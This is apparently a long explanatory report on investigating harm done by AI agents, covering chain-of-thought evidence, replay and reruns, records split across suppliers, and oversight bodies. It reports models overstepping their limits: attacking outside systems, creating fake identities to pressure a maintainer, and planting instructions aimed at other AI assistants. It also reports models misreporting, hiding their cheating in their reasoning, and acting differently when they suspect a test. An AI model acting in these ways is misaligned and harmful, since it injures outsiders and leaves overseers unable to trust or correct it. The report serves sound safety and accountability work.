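| Hint study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 43% |

At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, reading the whole transcript and finding no mention of the shortcut would barely move her estimate from 50%. Finding a mention would be strong evidence at any of these rates, because a model is unlikely to report a shortcut it didn't take.

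Companies may not be able to prevent this just by leaving reasoning out of their penalties for cheating. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), researchers trained openly available models on tasks the models could pass by cheating. In some runs, they added a common penalty for drifting too far from how the model wrote before the training. Those models learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem. A likely explanation is that cheating earned the reward, while the penalty favoured reasoning that still looked like the model's earlier, honest work.

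### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic warns that more capable models may recognise when someone is evaluating them and behave better during the test. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The report draws on interviews with experts to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

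If a model suspects it is being watched, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. It may also write its reasoning partly for the examiner, as the private-note experiment suggests Mythos 5 did with its answers.

An agent can also find harm acceptable because it thinks nothing is real. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercises, its newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, but only when they had said that the environment was a simulation. They were right, so these rates are hard to apply to the real world. A pilot with passengers on board does not mistake the aircraft for a flight simulator, but Anthropic thinks its training may encourage models to make that kind of mistake, because many of its training environments are simulations.

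### The case for reading it anyway

Despite these weaknesses, written reasoning was the main evidence of motive in the Hugging Face case. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the program that would score their work, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%, although an outsider who saw agents copying private datasets would naturally assume that they wanted the answers to their tasks. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but the two motives would have been very hard to tell apart from a log of the agents' actions alone.

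The reasoning also showed that agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. This admission is more believable than Mythos 5's talk of a simulation because it counts against the agent that wrote it. Courts give more weight to admissions than to excuses for much the same reason. The investigators could also compare the agents' reasoning with the messages the agents sent one another.

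Reasoning is also useful for catching problems early. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, describes using one model to read another's reasoning and detect cheating on coding tasks. This could work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs, even when the monitor was the weaker model. The researchers then used the monitor's verdicts in training. A little of this training made agents more capable and better behaved, but with enough of it they learned to hide their intentions.

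The blogger thezvi argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that a company that sees a model planning to cheat should never train the plan away, however tempting that is, because the model learns to hide its thinking and the company loses its best means of noticing misbehaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google doesn't punish models for what they write in their reasoning, and that the accidental penalty illustrates why.

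OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues think this may be why its agents put so much effort into disguising their actions but apparently none into disguising their reasoning. The limits on using cockpit recordings against pilots serve a similar purpose.

Companies can break the rule without meaning to. Anthropic found that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to use written reasoning. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to fix this. An investigator who wants to rely on a model's reasoning should therefore ask the provider whether training ever rewarded or penalised that reasoning.

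The public also needs to be able to see the reasoning, but companies have competing interests. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 verbatim extracts in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version to protect its intellectual property, so they paraphrased others. In some of the paraphrases, they marked phrases whose meaning they were unsure of.

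## Can a failed run be played back?

After finding the empty parcel, the furniture shop's manager might type the same request again and watch. Suppose this time the agent waits for the warehouse system, which reports that no chair has arrived, and refuses the refund. She now knows that the agent can do the job properly, but not why it failed before or how often it will fail again.

Repeating a request usually produces a different run, so an investigator can learn more about a failure from replay or resampling. A replay steps through the recorded run with the recorded outputs put back in place, so the investigator can see what happened. Resampling runs the model many times from the same starting point to see how often it behaves the same way.

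### Why the same request gives a different run

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. At step 4 of the shop's run, the model might have given a 60% chance to words that treat the parcel as returned and 30% to words that question it. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token, so the same request should get the same answer every time.

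Running a model again on the same input often doesn't reproduce its output, even at temperature zero. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published an experiment in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and the other eight gave it as New York City.

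The cause was rounding. Suppose you add 1,000, 4 and 4, rounding to three significant figures at each step. Adding from the left gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, while adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Computers keep more digits but have the same problem. A server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Other people's traffic can therefore slightly change the model's probabilities, which is enough to change the choice when two tokens are almost tied.

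He and colleagues rewrote the operations responsible so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, the repair raised the time for 1,000 answers from 26 seconds to 42. A company would have to use the repair every day, and accept the delay, for it to help in an investigation, because turning it on afterwards can't recreate the rounding on a busy server months earlier. At temperatures above zero, the company would also have to store the random numbers the software used.

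Exact arithmetic can't reproduce a run if the model has changed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that companies update their models and redirect requests between them without notice. The outside world changes too. The carrier may have corrected its tracking page since March, and PyPI took down Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour. The machine that Anthropic's internal research model was meant to attack shut down automatically after 24 hours, in the middle of the run.

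A run is even harder to play back when the agent interacts with others. On OpenAI's message board, an agent's next action depended on which notes the others had posted by then. Repeating one agent's run faithfully would mean repeating the runs of hundreds of others, with the same timing.

### Two hundred steps

Small differences add up because each step feeds into the next. Suppose each of 200 steps has a 99% chance of matching the original, provided everything before it matched. The whole run then has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of matching. If each step has a 99.9% chance, the figure rises to 82%. But Mythos 5's run against PyPI had 1,881 actions, and at 99.9% per action, a run that long would have only about a 15% chance of matching. For an even chance of matching the whole run, each action could have no more than about a 1 in 2,700 chance of differing.

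An exact match is a stricter standard than most investigations need. One run can answer "Queens" and another "New York City" and both can be right, because Queens is part of the city. Similarly, the shop's agent could check the carrier before the warehouse and still send the same refund. But some small differences change the outcome. If the warehouse system had responded after 29 seconds instead of timing out at 30, the agent would probably never have opened the tracking page.

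### Putting the recorded outputs back

Replay avoids these problems because it reuses recorded responses from the model and the outside world instead of requesting new ones. The recorder must therefore have stored every original response. An investigator who may also want to resample later needs a few more items recorded.

| What to store | In the shop's run | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
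| The exact text the model read at each step | Standing instructions, the employee's request and all earlier results | Nobody can tell what the model knew when it chose the refund |
| Everything the model wrote | Its reasoning and its requests to tools | The replay would have to ask the model again and might get a different answer |
| Every result from a tool, including errors | The warehouse timeout and the tracking page as it looked that day | The page may have changed, and a live rerun could send a second $240 |
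| The model's version and settings | The version in use on 9 March and its temperature | Resampling would test a different model |

Playing back a long run also requires the summaries made during it. A model can read only so much text at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary can change how the model sees its situation. When Anthropic paused the recording of the PyPI run to question Mythos 5, the model almost never acknowledged possible real-world harm before the second compaction, but did so in about 40% of its answers just after it. Someone who stored the full history but not the summaries would be looking at text the model could no longer see.

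NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder, has a replay mode that serves recorded results back to the agent's software. If the software departs from the recording in any way, the replay stops with an error. This strictness prevents made-up results from being mixed with recorded ones. A replay would presumably also stop at any gap left by a recording failure. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has made several changes to replay since his published evaluation of the system and leaves testing them to future work.

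Replay is good at exposing faults in the ordinary software around a model. For example, the shop's software may have cut off the end of the warehouse's error message, "do not process returns until service resumes". Stepping through the run would show that the model never received those words.

But a replay of the shop's run will send the same pretend refund every time, whether the model would make that choice again in 90 runs out of 100 or in only two. Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes that "'Run it again' is a new experiment, not a reproduction." He is warning against relying on reruns as records, but the manager needs an experiment to find out how often the agent makes this mistake.

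### A lucky ending

In one of Anthropic's incidents, the internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic resampled the run by restarting it many times from just before that moment and allowing up to ten more actions in each rerun. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns, although the original transcript alone suggests that it behaves well once it understands the facts.

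The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten further actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But if a model that continues once tends to keep going, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Researchers can also change one thing before each batch of reruns to test what caused the model's behavior. The model never backed off when they replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and it always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. The real name therefore had an effect, but on its own it did little to make the model back off.

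They also tested whether Mythos 5 would obey a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one step came in between, and in 40% when three did. An instruction given at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have little effect on the model by the end. This would be hard to learn from the transcript of a run in which nobody gave a reminder.

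Researchers found possible fixes by changing what the model was told in some reruns. In one set, they told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and in every rerun it gave up within four steps of finding that its target had disappeared. In another, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 a notice on the real company's system forbidding access. The share of reruns in which it accessed that system fell from about 69% to 23%, and in most of the remaining cases it only read data. Showing it an official record that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, since Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real.

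Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. These runs used Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercises and did not repeat the misconfigured tests. Another AI model simulated the surroundings and tried to draw out misbehaviour, which Anthropic warns probably raised the rate. The 82% figure is useful for comparing Mythos 5 with other models in the same exercises, but it is weak evidence of how often the original incident would recur.

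Reruns of the real transcripts have their own bias. They usually begin after the model has already done questionable things, and seeing those actions in its history may be part of why it continues. In the longer reruns, Anthropic's researchers had a Claude model invent the tool results, which may differ from what a real server would have returned.

### The fake contributors

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used reruns to study an incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must find a hidden piece of data. It did 122 runs across seven models. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the model providers' filters against hacking.

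On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff reviewed the agent's activity and found that Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Some of the unsanctioned activity dated from 25 July, and AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran.

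Mythos 5 had researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

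AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the 122 runs. Two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest from Mythos 5, which acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because Mythos 5 also acted outside its task in some runs with correct instructions.

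These runs would be particularly hard to repeat. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them. AISI and GitHub have since removed what the agents left behind, so agents in a new run would not find it.

### Sixteen corrections and a prohibition

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore restarted the model from a compaction summary instead of running the whole task again. They edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A separate program without internet access generated realistic results for the model's actions, using information from the original transcripts.

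During the incident, Mythos 5 called the maintainers "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. To test whether correcting this mistake would stop the attack, the researchers wrote 16 edits that could be used together, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. When asked separately with about four edits in place, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16 in place, it attacked in every rerun.

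The researchers then added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack. It attacked anyway in three of 25 reruns, which is alarming, although with so few reruns the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The ban did prevent the attack in the other 22, whereas 16 pieces of information had prevented none. The edited summaries still described a plan to attack, so the model was reading contradictory notes. Developers would normally put a ban in the system or user prompt, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that Mythos 5 would ignore one there as often.

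Researchers tested seven models this way, and six often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

Mythos 5 took some unsanctioned action in 9 of the 43 original runs (21%), which is a guide to how often a similar evaluation might go wrong. When it was restarted at the point where it was about to submit the code, it attacked every time unless the researchers forbade it. These reruns show that the model's plan was already fixed by then, and that more facts about the maintainer would not have prevented the attack.

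Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how widespread the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

### Once in 1,000 runs

Low rates like Mythos 5.1's are hard to measure, for the same reason that random audits seldom find rare harm. If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that it won't occur in any of 100 independent reruns.

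| True rate | Chance that 100 reruns miss it | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | About 30,000 |

If the shop's agent refunds an empty parcel once in 1,000 returns, the manager could rerun the agent 100 times, see nothing wrong and conclude that the first failure was a one-off. But at 50,000 returns a year, the agent will make the mistake about 50 times.

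The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took between about 10 and 34 hours, so 3,000 complete reruns would take at least 30,000 hours of agent time, though a company can run many at once. Restarting shortly before the critical decision takes far less time, and a behaviour that is rare across whole runs may be common from there. But investigators can only choose that point because they already know what went wrong. Reruns from step 4 of the shop's task also won't show how often the warehouse system times out, and a timeout is why the agent reached step 4 without a proper answer.

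### Nobody re-flies a crash

Air crash investigators work without repeating the crash, by combining the recording with what they know about how aircraft fly. After birds disabled both engines of an Airbus over New York in 2009, the NTSB had pilots in a simulator try to reach an airport from the same position. Some who turned back at once succeeded, but an attempt that allowed 35 seconds to recognise the problem and decide what to do failed. On this view, investigators of AI agents need good simulators rather than exact repeats of failed runs.

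That is a fair reply, and Anthropic and AISI have in effect built such simulators. But investigators can trust a flight simulator because engineers can calculate lift and drag, and the same equations hold for the next aircraft of that type. Nobody has equations that predict how one extra sentence will change a model's next action. Investigators have to run the model to find out, so they need the original model.

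Another model is a poor substitute for the original when replaying a failed run. Anthropic started several models from the point in the internal research model's transcript where it began to attack its target's neighbours. On the next turn, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time, while Opus 5 almost never did. When started from the point in Mythos 5's transcript where it settled on its PyPI plan, Opus 5 held back every time. Someone who had lost the original models and replayed both incidents with Opus 5 would have reached opposite conclusions about them.

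This is a practical problem in the Hugging Face case. According to Wijk and colleagues, most of the agents in that attack did not run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the models in the evaluation included an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Outsiders can't rent an internal model, so they can resample it only if OpenAI still has it and agrees to run it for them.

Unlike a wing in a wind tunnel, a model may recognise that it is in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs in the 100 challenges that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of their reruns of the incident. They suspect that Opus 5.5 behaved well partly because it more often recognised that its conduct was being tested.

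However, researchers can return a model to the same moment hundreds of times, with no memory of what followed, and change one sentence of its input. The NTSB can't do this with a pilot, because a captain who survives an accident and repeats the flight in a simulator already knows how it ended.

The shop's manager could use this too, if her supplier still offers the same version of the model. She could restore the run at step 4 with the payment system disconnected, let the model continue from there 100 times, and then repeat the test with an added rule that a return counts as arrived only when the warehouse confirms it. If the pretend refunds fall from 60 to none, she has a likely cause and a repair to try. She should still check real refunds against the warehouse list, because an agent that makes this mistake 3% of the time would get through all 100 reruns without an error in about one test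 out of 20.

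## Who holds the evidence when many firms use the same model and tools?

The furniture shop's manager depends on her model supplier for that test and on other companies for much of the remaining evidence. Her agent needs a model, connecting software, tools and hosting, together called an agent stack, and many other businesses may rent the same parts.

An airline carries both flight recorders on its own aircraft, so one organisation can hand over the whole recording after an accident. If a shop's AI agent emails a customer's home address to a stranger, six parties may each hold part of the record.

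| Party | Its role | Records it probably holds | What it may lack or withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Rents out the model | Requests and answers while it stores them, model versions, training data | A contract may stop it storing requests and answers. It can treat training data as a trade secret. |
| Maker of the connecting software | Supplies the program that links the model to the tools | Its code and a history of changes | It may know nothing about the run if the shop installed the program on its own machines. |
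| Tool maker | Runs the email service | The message, recipient and time | It deletes messages on its own schedule. |
| Host | Supplies the computers | Network connections, start and stop times | A temporary machine's files disappear when it shuts down. |
| Deployer | The shop | Instructions, transcripts, customer details | It may never have switched on full logging, and it may fear a lawsuit. |
| Affected third party | The customer | Perhaps a puzzled note from the stranger | She can't see what happened inside the other five. |

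The customer has the strongest reason to investigate and almost nothing to work with.

### Records that nobody kept

The provider may not have a copy of what the customer sent and what the model answered. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse by business customers, and these may include that content. Approved customers can have it left out under a zero-data-retention contract. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a similar arrangement, in which Anthropic doesn't store requests or answers after returning the answer. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want such terms because the text may contain their clients' secrets.

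"Zero" retention has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are automated checks for harmful content. If a customer has Anthropic host the whole agent rather than just the model, the transcripts normally last until the customer deletes them. Neither company's contract covers data the agent sends to an outside tool; the tool company's policy applies to that data. If the shop rents Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is responsible for handling the data.

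These contracts limit only what the provider keeps. The shop can still store its own copy of everything it sends and receives, and it should, because it can't get one from the provider later. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible under zero retention, but suggest that strict rules on who qualifies for it could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse.

Anthropic normally requires at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says this is because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Many honest mistakes can also be detected only this way.

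### Fifty failures a day

When firms share a model or tool, a defect in it reaches all of them at once, and the records needed to investigate any one failure are split among several companies.

Suppose 500 firms use the same connecting software, and each firm's agents take a million actions a day. The software sometimes cuts off the end of an error message, which makes one action in 10 million go wrong. Across all 500 million daily actions, that causes 50 failures a day, but each firm sees one only about every ten days. A retailer refunds an empty parcel, a hotel chain double-books a room, and an insurer writes to an old address. These failures look unrelated, so the hotel chain wouldn't think to contact the retailer.

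Each firm can reasonably take its failure for a fluke. If a firm becomes suspicious at its fourth failure, about 30 days will have passed since the first, and a log that keeps entries for 30 days will be deleting the evidence of that first failure.

If an update doubles the failure rate, a firm that averaged three failures a month will average six. But at the old rate, it would still have had six or more in about one month out of 12 by chance, so the firm can't conclude much from one bad month. Across all 500 firms, the daily total rises from about 50 to about 100. At the old rate, that total would usually fall between 36 and 64, so anyone who could see all the reports would notice the change within a day.

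Combined reports also help locate the defect, because they allow comparisons that a firm with one failure can't make. If 300 of the firms use the software with one company's model and 200 use it with another's, and the failures split about 30 to 20, the defect probably isn't in either model.

In practice, firms would miss many failures. If they noticed only one in ten, each firm would see a failure about every 100 days, but together they would still see five a day, and a doubling of that rate would be clear in about a week.

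### Four AI companies and one tester

A shared defect of this kind came to light in July 2026. According to Anthropic, all four of its intrusions happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, Irregular. This security company tests models for several leading AI developers. Neither company knew that the test machines could reach the internet until Anthropic searched its transcripts.

Other developers had the same problem. OpenAI attributes an incident with its models to a misconfigured Irregular test environment, and *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (Semafor, 2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's testing. Google was the last to disclose. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular says the breaches at all four companies were one issue and that it told them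 in late July.

Each developer had its own model's transcripts, but Irregular worked with all four and was best placed to see that their accidents had one cause. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledges that it unintentionally made internet access available. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that when asked in August whether any other clients had been affected, a spokesperson declined to go into details. Irregular may owe its clients confidentiality, but an organisation that a client's model had broken into would not know to look for evidence of the break-in.

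It is also unclear who should have caught the problem. In a letter of 2 September, Rep. Casar (2026) asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July, whether they had collected network logs, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". A network log lists the machines a computer has contacted. In a test that should be sealed off, any connection to a public address is a warning, so this log would have been much easier to check than the transcripts.

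Anthropic had conceded in July that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. This implies that some network logs existed, but it doesn't show who was responsible for reading them. Casar complained that Anthropic had not released its logs, which left outsiders unable to test its claim that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the intrusions.

### Matching the two halves of an intrusion

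In the Hugging Face case, the attacker's side and the victim each held part of the evidence. Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, points out that a target sees only what its own systems record, while the agents' operator has a fuller record. The victim may have to replace passwords or rebuild servers before it gets that record. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' transcripts.

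Shared logins made it harder to tell who had done what. OpenAI's agents shared a login for the package store, so it was impossible to tell from the login which agent had written a given message. On 10 July, one agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Any agent could then act under the name of an uninvolved customer.

The agents also sent requests through other companies. In one case, an agent used a public web-testing service to build a very long web address that contained a small page of code, then had a screenshot service open it. The code used a stolen credential to fetch data from Hugging Face and displayed the data on the page. The agent then read the passwords for a storage system from the screenshot the service returned. Hugging Face's log of this theft would contain a request from the screenshot service's browser,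 with nothing to connect it to OpenAI.

Investigators connected the two halves on 20 July because the same items appeared in both: stolen Hugging Face credentials, the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package store, and the outside storage account where the agents kept stolen data and attack files. Credentials are long random strings, so two unrelated investigations would be very unlikely to find the same ones.

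The match depended partly on luck, because the agents had kept using one account from 9 to 13 July. An intruder that used a new account each time would have left less to compare. The match also required OpenAI to contact the victim, since neither company could search the other's files. OpenAI refers to the storage company only as "Organization 1", so outsiders can't ask that company what it recorded.

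The package store ran on software that a company called JFrog makes and that others also use. OpenAI ran this copy on its own systems, so JFrog depended on OpenAI for evidence of the attack. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaws the agents had exploited and helped it check the repairs, which other users of the software needed too.

### What each level of access can establish

In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue that an investigation depends first on what the investigator can access. In their invented example, a financial advice firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate the incident.

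| Access | Investigator | Evidence available | What the investigator can establish | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ("white-box") | Model provider | The model's internal numbers, training data and training settings | Corrupted training examples probably caused the steering | High |
| Partial ("grey-box") | The advice firm | Instructions, documents the assistant looked up, logs and actions | A suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the firm's safety checks ran as configured | Medium |
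| Outside only ("black-box") | Regulator | Answers, times and the reported model version | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its cause could lie in the model or in what it was given to read | Low |

The regulator has to experiment on a stand-in that imitates the original model. It then learns that the provider has updated the original, so nobody outside the provider can check whether the current model is the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want providers to supply "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated record that links a particular behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it.

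They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. A model's working memory may be overwritten within a single request, and the text it read is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logged it. The model and its training data last longest, but the provider holds them. As a result, the evidence that could best explain an incident is often the hardest for the people first affected to get.

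The scheme helps judge how much to believe an investigator, though its designers have not tested it on a set of real cases. The 2026 incidents suggest that full access is less decisive than the example implies. Anthropic had its models, their training records and tools for looking inside them, but still found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. An investigator's access can also vary across parts of the same event. Hugging Face could examine its own servers in full but could see the agents only from outside. This was enough to work out what the agents had taken, but not why.

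### Identifiers, preservation and shared reports

The run number that the shop could attach to its refunds is a simple agent identifier, a code that travels with an agent's requests and lets the recipient find out who is responsible. It could work like a car's number plate, which anyone can write down but only the registry can match to a name. If the shop's email service, host and payment company all stored the code, an investigator could collect one run's records from each of them. The connecting software should add the code, because an agent might leave it out. Philadelphia police could have traced the false murder tip to Anthropic if the tip had carried such a code.

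Ezell and colleagues want logs to include the time, the model involved, and anonymised user and session identifiers. Anonymity matters because a permanent identifier for each customer would let all these companies combine what they know about that customer. Using a new identifier for every run avoids most of this, as long as only the deployer can link it to a person. Identifiers would help less against intruders with stolen logins, who would leave them out, and a go-between such as the screenshot service would probably drop them.

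Identifiers would also make a narrow duty to preserve data workable for ordinary mistakes. Once someone reported harm, every supplier would keep its records of that run and go on deleting the rest as usual. This is much less intrusive than requiring them to keep everything for years. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that companies extend when an investigation needs it, with longer periods for agents that do riskier work, such as spending money. Someone would still have to report the harm before the records were deleted, and several of the 2026 incidents took months to find.

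Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to preserving records than to publishing them. A provider can keep an old model version without showing it to competitors. If an incident is serious enough, the provider can let investigators test the model on its premises, as Ezell and colleagues propose. The provider has a better case for refusing to publish attack methods or a customer's files.

Pooled incident reports need even less information. The date, the kind of failure and the versions of the model and software involved are enough for someone to notice the doubling among the 500 firms. Firms may still hold back, because a report could reveal their suppliers or help someone sue them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's new law on the most powerful models gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They want reports to be less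 burdensome to file and to come from the whole supply chain, partly because developers can't observe what goes wrong when people run downloaded models on their own machines.

Privacy can also be a reason not to pool records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement, announced in September 2026, for customers who don't want Anthropic to hold their data. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans them for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen credentials, and sends any alerts to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the records.

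That arrangement seems good for a bank with confidential files. But if 500 customers each received one puzzling alert every ten days, each might dismiss it. Customers could send Anthropic a count of alerts by type, without the text, and keep nearly all of their privacy.

### Grounding a whole type

Airlines around the world also fly the same few types of aircraft, and regulators can ground every aircraft of a type when one fails. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until their operators had inspected them. Alaska and United soon reported loose parts on other aircraft. If the same holds for AI, sharing a model is an advantage, because one investigation can protect everyone who uses it.

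That is true of aircraft largely because of paperwork that exists before anything goes wrong. A regulator approves each design through type certification, and the company holding the certificate must report certain defects. Each aircraft has a serial number and must match the approved design or an approved modification of it. Registration links each aircraft to an owner. The FAA could therefore identify which aircraft had the panel, find out who operated them and order every operator to act. Airlines also report mechanical faults to a common FAA database, so a fault that is rare at each airline can still show up as a pattern.

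Records can be missing. Investigators found that the panel had left the factory without four bolts, and Boeing could not produce a record of its staff removing and refitting the panel. But investigators knew that such a record should exist and which company should have it.

Usually, nobody approves an agent's combination of components or has to answer for it as a whole. A shop might choose a model, connecting software and an email tool from separate companies, any of which can change its part overnight. The model provider knows who pays it, but may not know which connecting software those customers use, and no register lists every firm using a given version.

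Unlike Boeing, a provider can switch off a model on its own servers for every customer at once, but it needs to know where all the copies are. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that it had shut down everything using the family of research models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. It later found another version from the same family and shut that down on 29 July. A developer that has released a model for download can't recall it.

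Switching off a whole model could also do more harm than the defect. For the 500 firms, it would stop 500 million actions a day to prevent 50 failures. Withdrawing one version of the connecting software, or pausing only refunds, would be closer to the FAA's order, which covered aircraft with one kind of panel rather than every 737. But a narrower shutdown requires someone to know which part is at fault and who uses it.

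Full type certification would be hard to apply to products whose parts change every few weeks, but a parts list would be easier. The deployer could store the versions of the model, connecting software and tools with each run, and register the versions it uses with its suppliers. A software maker that discovered its product had been cutting off error messages could then warn all 500 firms, and each could search its transcripts for runs that used the faulty version.

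## Who investigates when an agent does harm?

US law requires the NTSB to investigate aircraft accidents and gives it power over companies even if they object, so it didn't need Boeing's permission to find out why the panel came off the Alaska Airlines 737. No US agency has the same duty when an AI agent does harm. Outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave them access, on terms it had agreed with them.

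### What the NTSB can demand

The president nominates the NTSB's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may come from one party. The FAA, rather than the Board, makes the rules for airlines. In 1974 Congress separated the Board from the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA, so that the Board could criticise the regulator too.

Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board may enter an accident site, inspect a company's records and facilities, and test parts. If someone refuses, the Board can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. Its investigation takes priority over other federal investigations unless the attorney general, after consulting the Board's chair, finds signs that a deliberate crime caused the accident.

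Under Annex 13, ICAO's standards for accident investigation, an inquiry's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and others apportion blame or liability. US law supports this by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so the family of a dead passenger cannot show a jury the Board's view of the cause. But the family can generally use the investigators' factual reports, which include measurements and instrument data, and hire its own experts to interpret them.

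Manufacturers take part in air accident investigations because they know things few outsiders do, such as how Boeing fits a door panel. The NTSB can make the airline, the manufacturers and the unions "parties" to an investigation. Parties supply technical staff but may not send lawyers or insurers, and they need the Board's permission to release what they learn. They help establish the facts and can propose findings, but the Board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause.

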